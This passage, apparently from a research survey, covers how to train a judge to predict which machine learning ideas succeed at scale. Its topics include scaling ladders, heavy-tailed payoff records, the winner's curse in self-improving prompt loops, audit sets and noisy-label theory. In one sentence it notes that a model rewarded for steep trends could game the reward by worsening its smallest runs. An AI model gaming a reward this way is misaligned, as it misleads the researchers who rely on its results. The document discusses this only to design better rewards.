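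Qiu and colleagues used μP and a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero) proportional to 1/width to get their nearly constant 1.4-fold speedup. The theory behind μP is exact only for infinitely wide networks. At realistic widths, the best learning rate still drifted for some optimizers, and they had to correct this by explicitly limiting the size of the updates or processing each matrix in blocks. Each new optimizer also needs its own μP derivation. They say this takes only a few lines, but a system that tests thousands of generated ideas would have to get it right each time.

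Wen and colleagues instead fitted curves to the best settings in 12 smaller experiments. At 1.2 billion parameters, the AdamW settings these curves predicted gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found in a full search. That is accurate enough for measuring large effects but not gains of 0.001. Both methods remove only the part of scale mismatch that comes from tuning, so they would not have changed the best number of passes through scarce text or the growing advantage of Transformers.

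### Rewarding the trend

A scaling ladder tests each idea at several sizes, so the reward can depend on how the gain changes with scale. In the example of A and B, one run of each idea and of the baseline at both 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, with a single-run noise of 0.004, would clearly show A's gain shrinking. A's gain at 10¹⁹ is 0.50 of its gain at 10¹⁸, with a standard error of about 0.13. For B the ratio is 1.0, but the standard error is about 0.8, so B's gain could be constant, growing or disappearing.

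Reducing B's error to 0.1 would take about 64 runs of each version at each size. Even then, if the estimated change is repeated over the seven remaining tenfold steps to 10²⁶, B's final gain could be anywhere from roughly 0.005 to 0.02, within one standard error either way. Testing a wider range of sizes would measure the trend better, but a size that needs 100 times the compute would use nearly all of the budget.

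This may be why trends did not help in DataDecide. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. The trends often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise.

Wang and Kanamori had more success because their effects were much larger. For each number of passes, they fitted a line to the extra loss at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extended it to the target size, and kept the three best candidates. At 520 million parameters, these included the best of the seven options for both medical papers and court decisions. Keeping the three best options at 80 million parameters would have missed it both times, raising the loss by 0.21 and 0.66. Keeping three candidates is also safer than relying on a single prediction. On Proof-Pile-2,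 for example, a curve fitted to the smallest models picked four passes at 520 million parameters, but eight was better.

The reward should be the predicted gain at the target scale, not the slope of the trend. A model rewarded for steep trends could succeed by proposing changes that make the smallest run worse.

### Occasional large runs

Larger runs are the only direct check on a trend, but laboratories tend to give them to ideas that did well in small runs. These runs can reveal that a promising idea fades at scale. An idea rejected after small runs may never get a large one, so the data will not show whether rejecting it was a mistake. Wang and Kanamori could show that their shortlist contained the best option only because they trained all seven options at 520 million parameters. Training only the shortlist at that size would have cost 65.6% less, including the small runs, but they could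 not have checked whether the shortlist had missed a better option.

A compromise is to scale up most of the winners and a few randomly chosen losers. Even this is impractical at the frontier, since one run of 10²⁶ operations uses as much compute as 100 million runs of 10¹⁸. Scaling up to 10²² operations is more realistic, since each run uses as much compute as 10,000 of the small ones. In the example, a run of that size would already show that B is better, but frontier runs would still be 10,000 times larger.

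König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, explain why smaller runs cannot replace this check. They treat each experiment as an estimate of the causal effect of a change to the training recipe. With enough repetitions, a controlled experiment on small models can reliably show that a change helps those models. But experiments on small models alone cannot show whether the change also helps a larger model, which is a question of external validity.

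Suppose one idea always gains 0.01, while another gains 0.01 up to 10²¹ operations, after which its gain starts to shrink. No number of experiments below 10²¹ operations can distinguish the two. Choosing between them requires a larger run or an assumption about how the gains continue.

Small runs often predict the results of large ones well. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. But that forecast was for a single recipe as it was scaled up, and König and colleagues found many failures when researchers extrapolated across different recipes. A judge has to compare recipes, so the large runs in its training data need to cover different kinds of ideas, including some that the small runs ranked poorly.

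## Records of research payoffs

A judge that never sees some kinds of idea succeed would lose little if all successful ideas had gains of similar size, but it could lose a great deal if a few successes account for most of the value of research. Economists have recorded what patents, drugs, startups and product changes turned out to be worth, and most of these records have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme values make up much of the total. Much less has been recorded about the value of machine learning ideas.

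### Patents, drugs and startups

Economists often describe a heavy tail with the power law

N = kV^(−α)

where N is the number of innovations worth at least V. Doubling V divides N by 2^α, so a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, estimated α for the most valuable cases in several samples.

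| Sample | Payoff | Share of value from the top tenth | α in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 772 German patents | owner's valuation | 88% | 0.87 |
| 118 patent bundles licensed by Harvard | royalties, 1977–1995 | 84% | 0.71 |
| 350–466 bundles licensed by six universities | royalties in one year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| 383 and 670 startup investments | gain or loss in value | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
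| 98 and 66 new drugs | estimated profits | 55% and 48% | 1.22 and 1.36 |

The startup samples include investments that lost money, but the patent and drug samples leave out most failures. The owners of the German patents all paid renewal fees for the full term, the university patents were all licensed, and the drugs all reached the market. Leaving out failures need not change α, which describes only the top of the distribution, but it hides how many failures there were for each success, which a judge would need to know.

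Scherer and colleagues' data on companies that went public in 1983–1986 show how much counting only the survivors can overstate returns. An investor who put $1,000 into each of the 110 companies would have had about 4.9 times the original investment by the end of 1995, close to the 4.6 times from the NASDAQ index. The 52 companies that still existed in 1995 returned 8.0 times the investment. The tail also became heavier over time, with α among the top quarter of surviving companies falling from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, so a record that stops early can make payoffs look more equal than they turn out to be.

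Estimates of how unequal research payoffs are also depend on the measure. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, found an α of around 0.7 for financial returns from patents, but 3 to 5 for patent citations. If citations to papers behave similarly, they understate how much more valuable the best research is. Vigil and Zhang (2022), in *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements*, review estimates based on owners' decisions to renew patents or let them lapse. In one such study, the top tenth of patents held 47% of the value in Germany, 56% in the UK and 69% in France. But a renewal shows only that a patent was worth more than the fee, so these estimates depend on an assumed distribution of value among the most valuable patents.

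### Product experiments at Bing

Online product tests are closer to machine learning experiments, because companies run many of them and record the failures. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied such tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Their 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, covers 1,466 tests with an average of about 20 million users each. The main score was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

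Most of the measured changes were tiny. The middle half spanned 0.036%, about what noise alone would produce, since the average standard error was 0.029%. The standard deviation was much larger, at 0.063%, because of a few extreme results. The largest, a gain of 1.525%, contributed about 40% of the variance. The reliability ratio is about 0.75 for the whole set but drops to 0.58 without that test. Because extreme results affect the ratio so much, it is a poor guide to the reliability of a typical result.

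Azevedo and colleagues estimated an α of 1.15 for this score, and between 0.84 and 1.32 for three similar ones. The newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) report in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* that researchers have also found heavy tails at Facebook and eBay.

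A few tests with serious bugs could make the results look heavy-tailed even if true effects followed a bell curve. The team therefore removed every test with signs of a fault. It also removed tests that ran for more than four weeks. Engineers often expected the ideas in these longer tests to be valuable, so removing them may have discarded some real successes.

### Gains from machine learning ideas

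Most of the gain in the AutoScientists search similarly came from two of its 75 experiments. This is only one search, though, and early changes have more room to improve a program than later ones.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most progress in efficiency came from the switch to Transformers and the corrected rule for dividing compute. They conclude that improvements whose benefit stays the same at every scale account for only a minor share. Their list includes only changes that the field adopted, so it cannot show how many similar-looking proposals failed.

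### How many outcomes a rare success requires

If one idea in 500 of a certain type succeeds, the chance that 500 outcomes include no success is (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 37%. A judge trained on a set with no successes would have no evidence that this type of idea ever works. About 1,500 outcomes would give a 95% chance of at least one success. About 5,000 would include ten successes on average, enough to estimate the success rate to within roughly a third. Si and colleagues' pretraining task took 3.3 GPU-hours per idea, so 5,000 outcomes for one type of idea would take about 17,000 GPU-hours at that rate.

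The judge must also be able to recognize the success. Kohavi calculates in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that when one idea in 500 works, and tests have a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, only 3.1% of statistically significant results are real. Very large successes are easier to identify. If a laboratory accepts only results at least five standard errors above zero, 500 useless ideas will almost never produce a false success, while an idea with a true effect of seven standard errors will pass about 98% of the time.

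Estimating the average payoff of a type of idea is even harder. When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the largest of n payoffs grows roughly as n^(1/α), so its contribution to the average shrinks only as n^(1/α − 1). Halving the error therefore takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data.

| α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| above 2 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.31 | 19 times |
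| 1.15 | about 200 times |
| 1 or below | no amount is enough |

Economists disagree about whether payoffs follow a power law. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997) found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, fitted German patents better. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look lognormal overall but argue that the extreme tail is heavier. The difference is large in theory, because a lognormal average always converges at the usual rate, but it may not help much in practice. With the lognormal curve that Vigil and Zhang fitted to French electronics patents, it would take about 9,000 patents to estimate the average value with a standard error of 10%.

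A judge can avoid some of this difficulty by learning from ranks or from the logarithm of the gain, but it then learns little about how much better the best ideas are. A judge that picks the better idea in 80% of pairs could still miss the 2% of ideas that produce most of the value.

### Many small tests or a few precise ones

Heavy tails also affect how to divide a budget between ideas. Azevedo and colleagues give a simple argument for this. Suppose a company adopts only ideas that score several standard errors above average. A test with n users has a standard error proportional to 1/√n, so it can detect effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n. Adding up the value of all the ideas above that point gives a total proportional to

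n^((α − 1)/2)

If α is below 3, this exponent is below 1, and doubling the size of a small test less than doubles its value. With α = 1.31, two half-size tests of different ideas are worth about 80% more than one full-size test. With α = 5, they are worth half as much as one full-size test, so it is better to test fewer ideas. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) concludes that if the tail is thin enough and the budget small enough, all the users should go into one test.

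Azevedo and colleagues estimated that a test on Bing with 1 million users would have 75% of the value of one with 20 million. In the later version of their paper, they estimated that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise productivity by about 17%.

This estimate assumes that the additional ideas are as good as those Bing already tests. That may be roughly true, because Bing's offline checks, which reject about 20% of ideas in some areas, seemed to predict test results poorly. The model also assumes that running a test has no fixed cost, that gains add up, and that the company can adopt every good idea. These assumptions fit machine learning less well, because someone has to code each idea, and two new optimizers may be alternatives that can't be used together.

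For machine learning, the model's most important assumption is that a smaller test is noisier but still correct on average. Running one seed instead of ten fits this assumption, but using a much smaller model does not, because scale mismatch can change which idea is better. The result therefore supports testing more ideas with fewer repetitions, but it does not show how small the models can be.

### Correcting extreme results

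The reliability ratio shrinks every measured gain by the same proportion, which is correct if true effects follow a bell curve. If their distribution has heavier tails, a moderately good result is probably luck, but a very large one is probably real. Azevedo and colleagues therefore fit a heavy-tailed curve to past results and use Bayes' rule to calculate the average true effect for each measured gain. The table compares the two corrections for a typical Bing test with a standard error of 0.0224%, using a bell curve with the same variance as the Bing data.

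| Measured gain | In standard errors | Estimate with a bell curve | Estimate with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0.003% | 0 |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.021% | 0.010% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.031% | 0.050% |

The heavy-tailed correction removes about four fifths of the middle result but less than two fifths of the largest. If adopting an idea takes no resources, any result above 0.47 standard errors is worth adopting. If adoption takes resources worth a 0.01% gain, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors.

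This correction requires a good estimate of the tail and bell-shaped measurement errors. If test data leaked into the training set, an experiment could show an enormous gain, and the correction would leave most of it in place. For machine learning, it is safer to have someone re-implement an idea with an extreme result before training a judge on that result.

Tripuraneni and Perrault (2021) recommend cutting off or strongly downweighting extreme data when analyzing large randomized trials, because a few extreme values can dominate the variance. This makes sense for observations within one test, but doing the same to the effects of different ideas would remove the successes that a judge most needs to learn about.

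### Training for the best of k attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, even if the developer will keep only the best idea. In the training run by Si and colleagues, the average reward improved but the best idea did not. An alternative objective, called max@k, is the expected highest reward among k attempts:

E[max(r₁, …, r_k)]

Suppose safe ideas always gain 1, while risky ideas have a 1% chance of gaining 50 and otherwise gain nothing. Safe ideas have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. But the best of ten risky ideas gains 4.8 on average, compared with 1 for the best of ten safe ideas.

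One way to train for max@k is to credit each attempt with how much it improves on the best of the others. If four ideas score 0.48, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.69, the last gets 0.18 and the others get zero. Training for the average would compare each score with the mean of 0.545, giving the last idea 0.145 and penalizing the other three. Training for max@k therefore puts less pressure on a model to abandon ideas that usually fail.

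*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives an estimate of the max@k gradient that is correct on average, and extends it to attempts generated by an earlier version of the model. Continuous rewards were crucial in its experiments, which suits research outcomes because they are usually measured on a continuous scale. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model making successive attempts needs to remember only its best reward so far and the reward accumulated in the current attempt. It also finds that learning for max@k is k times more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning. If that factor applies to the number of experiments, training for the best of eight ideas would take eight times as many experiments. The objective also gives credit to lucky results, since the best measured result tends to overstate its true effect.

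A related problem is deciding which type of idea to try next. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payoffs. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) studies a version in which only the largest payoff counts. The player's regret after T choices is the expected largest payoff from always using the best arm for this purpose, minus the expected largest payoff from the player's own choices.

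The best arm for finding a single large payoff may have a low average. Suppose one arm has α = 3 and a minimum payoff of 2, so its average is 3. A second arm has a heavier tail, with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 0.5, and its average is 1.5. The largest of 100 payoffs is, on average, about 13 for the first arm and 29 for the second. In Carpentier and Valko's simulations, a standard method called UCB settled on the arm with the highest average and did worse than their method whenever another arm had a heavier tail. When the same arm had the highest average and the heaviest tail, UCB also did well and found that arm sooner than their method did.

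Tails are hard to compare because most payoffs contain little information about them. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) splits each arm's payoffs into batches, takes the largest from each batch, and compares a quantile of these maxima, so that one extreme payoff cannot decide the comparison. This method still needs enough trials of each arm to include some large successes, which means thousands of experiments for types of idea that succeed once in 500 tries.

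### When small gains add up

Many machine learning gains are small, but a laboratory can combine them. Ten changes that each improve efficiency by 5% improve it by 63% in total if they don't interfere with each other. Average reward is a sensible objective for this kind of work, and a judge that reliably recognizes modest improvements is useful even if it never identifies a breakthrough.

The choice of metric can also thin the tail of recorded payoffs. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a large saving in compute may appear as a small change in loss. A judge trained to predict loss would therefore get fewer extreme targets than one trained to predict compute savings. Its training signal would be steadier, but the large savings would be as valuable as before.

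Bing's tests can hardly show what the tail looks like for its two long-run measures of user engagement. The measured changes in one varied no more than its average standard error, and those in the other varied less. With so little visible signal, the estimated α of about 4 for both measures is only weak support for the view that tails matter less.

Small gains probably dominate when researchers refine an existing training recipe, as in the speed-record project. The case for heavy tails is stronger for new architectures, since the switch to Transformers produced a far larger gain than the typical improvement that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A laboratory could check which case applies by estimating the tail from its own experiments, provided it has kept records of its failures. Azevedo and colleagues estimated tails from nearly 1,500 tests, and some of their estimates still had wide 95%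 intervals.

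## Statistics of picking the best measured result

A laboratory that tests many ideas usually keeps the one with the best result. Which idea ranks first depends partly on luck, so the best measured result tends to overstate the idea's true effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. This bias often distorts the recorded effect more than it affects the choice of idea, which matters here because a judge learns from the recorded effect.

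### How large the overstatement is

The winner's curse occurs even if every measurement is correct on average. Call the idea with the best result A and the idea with the largest true effect B. A's true effect can't exceed B's, and A's result is at least as good as B's, so

(A's true effect − A's result) ≤ (B's true effect − B's result)

Which idea is B doesn't depend on the measurements, so the right side averages zero. The left side therefore averages zero or less, so A's result is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse.

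The size of the overstatement is easy to calculate for bell-shaped distributions. If true effects have an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, and the noise has a standard deviation of e, the best of K results averages

m × √(s² + e²)

where m is the average largest value among K draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64). Multiplying by the reliability ratio gives the winner's average true effect. With 16 ideas and s = e = 1, the winner measures about 2.5, the ratio is 0.5, and the winner is truly worth about 1.25. The truly best of the 16 ideas would be worth 1.77, so a single run of each still finds a fairly good idea.

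| Experiment | Total runs | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ideas, one run each | 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 16 ideas, four runs each | 64 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 64 ideas, one run each | 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

With 64 runs, testing 64 ideas once each finds a slightly better winner than testing 16 ideas four times each, but it overstates the winner's gain by 1.66, compared with 0.39 for the 16 ideas. A laboratory that only wants a good idea should test more ideas, while one that wants accurate training data for a judge may prefer to test fewer ideas more times each.

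### Loops that improve their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions, in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The loop scored them on a small selection set of questions and kept the best version if it beat the current one. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Another 600 questions, which the loop never used, gave a better estimate of each instruction's accuracy.

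Their statistical model splits each measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + separate error

The shared error arises because the loop compares all four versions with the same instruction on the same questions. If the current instruction happens to do badly on those questions, every new version looks too good. Roughly half of the error variance was shared. The shared error does not affect which version comes first, only whether the winner appears to beat the current instruction. On fresh questions it averages zero, and the overstatement of the best version is

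(1 − r) × m × √(s² + e²)

where e now covers only the separate errors and r is the reliability ratio calculated from them.

Keeping a change only when its measured gain is positive adds to the bias if most changes are harmful. If a new version is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise, its measured gain will still be positive 16% of the time, and those positive measurements will average about half a standard deviation. Harmful changes were common in these loops. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later versions were improvements, depending on the model and task.

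The statistical model's predictions were accurate on average. In the first round with 16 selection questions, the measured gains of accepted changes were too high by 9.1 percentage points, and the statistical model predicted 9.0. It was less accurate for individual combinations of model and task. It predicted an overstatement of 5.9 points for one combination where the actual figure was 1.9, and 7.0 for another where it was 12.9.

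For their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses and a plan before the first run. They used four combinations of model and task, a new set of 600 held-out questions, and eight random seeds for each acceptance rule. The examples of mistakes that the model saw when rewriting came from a separate pool, so changing the size of the selection set changed only the measurement. With 16 selection questions, the final score of the basic keep-if-better rule was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points above. These are the results for all five hypotheses:

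| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| 256 questions overstate accuracy less than 16 | Supported in three settings, by about 15 points; 10.5 points on Banking77 (p = 0.058) |
| 256 questions lead to larger real gains than 16 | Supported on TREC (10.5 and 6.4 points more), not on GSM8K (1.6 ± 2.2) |
| With 16 questions, keep-if-better makes Banking77 worse | Not supported (−0.6 ± 0.7 points) |
| A threshold calibrated on pilot runs beats keep-if-better | Not supported (−2.1 ± 1.1 points) |
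| Choosing on half the questions and confirming on the rest beats keep-if-better | Not supported (−1.6 ± 1.2 points) |

In theory, if new versions have an average true effect of μ and independent errors, accepting a change raises expected accuracy only when its measured gain exceeds the calibrated threshold, −μe²/s². This threshold is positive when the average change is harmful. In separate tests of single decisions on fresh questions, the calibrated rule gained 0.77 points per decision over keep-if-better with 16 questions, but it did not improve whole runs.

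One reason may be that keep-if-better becomes stricter by itself when the loop reuses its questions, because later versions must beat an earlier winner's lucky score, as in AutoScientists. Later changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, about half the 9.7 points that the model predicts for fresh questions. In an exploratory test on TREC, drawing new questions every round doubled the number of accepted changes but lowered the final real gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. The test used only three seeds per condition, so this is weak evidence.

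Strict rules also reject real gains. On TREC, a conventional significance test with 16 questions accepted only three changes in 16 runs, while the keep-if-better rule accepted 41. Final accuracy with the significance test was 7.4 points lower for one model and 12.3 points lower for the other.

### Overstated scores and bad choices

The same study shows that a search can make a good choice even when the chosen candidate's score is far too high. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a published program that searches for better instructions, with validation sets of different sizes but the same total number of evaluations. On TREC, with 16 validation questions, the reported gain was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 17.0 and the real gain was 19.0. The smaller set let GEPA collect 91 candidates instead of 9, which apparently made up for the noisier scores. This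 is similar to testing 64 ideas once each instead of 16 ideas four times each.

A larger validation set can improve the choice by measuring candidates more accurately, provided the number of candidates does not depend on the set's size. MIPROv2, another such program, considered almost the same proposed instructions with 16 validation questions as with 256, and using the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

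*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the term "overtuning" for cases where aggressive optimization of a noisy validation score ends with settings that do worse on unseen data. It reanalyzes large sets of past searches to find out how often this happens and how it depends on dataset size, the metric and the search method. In one example from Hu and Tang, MIPROv2 with 16 questions had a reported gain of 5.0 points on Banking77 while real accuracy fell by 1.6 points, although the fall is less than two standard errors.

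The noise in Hu and Tang's loops comes from testing instructions on a limited number of questions and, especially on GSM8K, from models that sometimes answer the same question differently. They did not study code changes or repeated training runs. The formula applies to any independent noise, but their results on acceptance rules may not hold when each evaluation is a separate training run.

### What a judge learns from winners

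Suppose the true effects of ideas in two families have the same distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Single runs have a noise of 1 in the first family and 3 in the second. A threefold difference is realistic, since Jain and Linares found that noise differed by a factor of about 20 between configurations of one program. A laboratory runs every idea once and records only those with a measured gain above 2.

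| | Noise of 1 | Noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ideas recorded | 8% | 26% |
| Average measured gain of recorded ideas | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Average true gain of recorded ideas | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Average true gain of all ideas | 0 | 0 |

In these records, the noisy family succeeds more than three times as often as the other and by larger amounts. A judge trained on them would learn to prefer the noisy family, even though the two families are equally good on average and the noisy family's recorded ideas are worth less than a third as much. More records of the same kind would not correct this preference. If the laboratory instead kept the best of 16 ideas from each family, the noisy family's best idea would measure 5.6 and be worth 0.56, while the other family's would measure 2.5 and be worth 1.25.

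Published results probably have the same bias, because researchers write up successes more often than failures. The simplest protection is to keep every outcome. The average measured gain over all ideas is zero in both families, so training a judge on the complete record would not bias it toward either one. The judge would need more outcomes from the noisy family to learn which of its ideas are good.

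### Shrinkage and audit sets

If only the winners' records remain, their inflated results can be corrected by shrinkage, which multiplies each result by its family's reliability ratio. The ratios for the two families are 0.5 and 0.1, so winning results of 2.5 and 5.6 shrink to the correct averages of 1.25 and 0.56. Using one ratio for both families would leave the noisier family's winner ahead. Shrinkage takes no extra runs, but it requires good estimates of the noise and of the spread of true effects. If the effects have heavy tails, it also requires a different formula.

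The alternative is to measure again with data not used in the selection. Hu and Tang tested this with an audit set of questions the loop had never used, scoring only the starting instruction and the current one on it. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimate of a loop's total gain, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Extra evaluations | Error with 16 selection questions | Error with 256 |
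|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 0 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection questions, shrinkage lowered the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7. For particular models and tasks, however, its estimates were still up to 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high on average. This is because the shared error moves all four versions together, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

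The 64-question audit removed the bias and reduced the error to 5.7 points, using a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so a single audited result is weak evidence of how much that loop gained. Many such results could still train a judge well, because their errors average out. When the loop used 256 questions for selection, its own score was more accurate than the 64-question audit.

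### Confirming winners with fresh seeds

For training runs, the equivalent of an audit is to rerun the winner with fresh seeds and record only the new results. AutoScientists partially does this with its second-seed rule for small gains. In the example of 16 ideas, four fresh runs of the winner would use 25% more compute and give an unbiased estimate of its true effect with a standard error of 0.5.

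*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how this can still be hard to interpret. Metoyer used two methods to search for extra rewards that help simulated agents learn to solve grid puzzles. CMA-ES concentrates its search around the best candidates so far, while the other method picks candidates at random. Each method tried 120 candidates, with three seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then reran the top three from each method with ten fresh seeds per task. Higher scores are better.

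| Method | Scores during the search | Scores with fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

Under the winner's curse, both groups should fall, but all three random-search finalists rose. The two groups had different fresh seeds, which Metoyer suggests may explain the difference, though the study did not test this. Giving all finalists the same fresh seeds would have made the comparison fairer.

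A score used to choose a winner is a biased estimate of how good that winner is. The rerun was also used to choose one winner from each method, so its scores have a smaller winner's curse of their own. In a final test with 20 more seeds, the CMA-ES winner averaged 0.593 over the two tasks, and the random-search winner fell from 0.632 to 0.581. This reversed the order of the two winners again, although the gap is well within the noise.

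### Tests that limit false acceptances

Other remedies try to keep false winners out of the record. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that remains valid however often someone checks it. It compares a new version of an agent with the current one on the same questions, as follows:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 1.5 when only the new version is right, and by 0.5 when only the current version is right.
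3. Ignore questions that both get right or both get wrong.
4. Accept the new version if the score reaches 20.

If the new version is no better, the score starts at 1 and does not grow on average, so it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test raises its false-positive rate.

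ZayxShawn tried PACE on small language models that edit their own instructions. In some runs, the possible changes included a planted one that raised the score by 57 points or more. Keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on new questions. PACE accepted only the planted change. When no large improvement was available, keep-if-better made 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE made almost none.

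This is good evidence that PACE rejects useless changes, but the planted improvement was very easy to detect. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well on it. With a smaller planted improvement, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained 18. PACE needs at least eight wins in a row to accept a change, or more wins if there are any losses, so a 16-question set will rarely be enough. The 1-in-20 limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce about five false acceptances. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if a loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same questions, or reuses the questions in later rounds.

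In *ScienceClaw*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) calculate the downside of a stricter rule for accepting updates. Their agent updates its own tools and procedures, and keeps an update only if results improve on separate validation tasks. If there are two such tasks, a simple rule accepts an update that improves more tasks than it worsens, while a stricter "noise guard" requires both to improve.

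| Update | Chance of improving / worsening each task | Accepted by the simple rule | Accepted by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 10% / 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Helpful | 50% / 10% | 65% | 25% |

These rates come from a probability model, not from counts of actual updates. Whether the guard is worthwhile depends on how common helpful updates are and what the record is for. If one update in ten is helpful, the guard raises the share of helpful updates among those accepted from 30% to 74%. It also rejects about three fifths of the helpful updates that the simple rule would have kept, which slows the search.

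Neither test corrects the size of an accepted gain. In the low-noise family above, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 increases the average true gain of recorded ideas from 1.3 to about 1.75, but the average overstatement grows by the same amount. A judge trained on the size of gains would still need values that have been shrunk or measured again.

### Separate scores for searching and certifying

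*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects the final reported result without changing the search. Its method, SIREN, freezes the list of candidates when the search ends. It then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, uses one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. It also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the weights.

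In tests with eleven language models on mathematics and law questions, the best candidate's reported score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, while SIREN's estimates averaged within 0.2 points of it. However, the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting used in the tests, a candidate that scores 35% gets only 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the rule comes close to averaging all the candidates. Part of the gap is therefore a real difference between the best candidate and the average one. SIREN's estimate also applies to a search procedure and its shortlist, so it is more useful for comparing search methods than for labeling one idea.

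*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general separation between choosing what to try next and deciding what counts as a discovery. An automated research system would use a noisy but easily obtained score for the first, and protected evidence, such as a hidden test or a replication, for the second. The paper compares this to software testing in which a program that generates random inputs is guided by how much of the code it has reached, but only a failure counts as a bug.

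In an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, agents submitted the solution with the best validation score. Choosing the solution with the best test score instead would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap is itself a winner's curse, because the solution with the best test score was probably lucky on the test. A paper by He and colleagues predicts that protected validation will reduce false discoveries and suggests controlled experiments to check this. Hu and Tang's audit results already support the basic idea on a small scale.

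A judge should learn from the certifying scores of rejected ideas as well as winners. If the laboratory with the two families remeasured only its recorded ideas, the fresh results would average 1.3 for the low-noise family and 0.4 for the noisy one, because selection works less well when results are noisy. A judge trained on these results would now underrate new ideas from the noisy family, which are just as good on average. The laboratory can remove this second bias by also remeasuring a random sample of the rejected ideas and weighting each result by the inverse of the chance that the idea would be remeasured. If it remeasures one rejected idea in ten, each of those results counts ten times.

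## Learning theory for noisy labels and rewards

Even when a record includes every rejected idea, many of its comparisons can have the wrong idea marked as better. Theory shows fairly precisely how much more data a judge needs to overcome these errors if they are random, but systematic errors can mislead a judge no matter how much data it has.

### Random errors in labels

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the standard model, random classification noise, in 1988. Every label is wrong with the same probability ρ, the label noise rate, and ρ is below one half. Suppose a judge picks the truly better idea in a share a of all pairs. It agrees with the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so its rate of agreement is

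a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a

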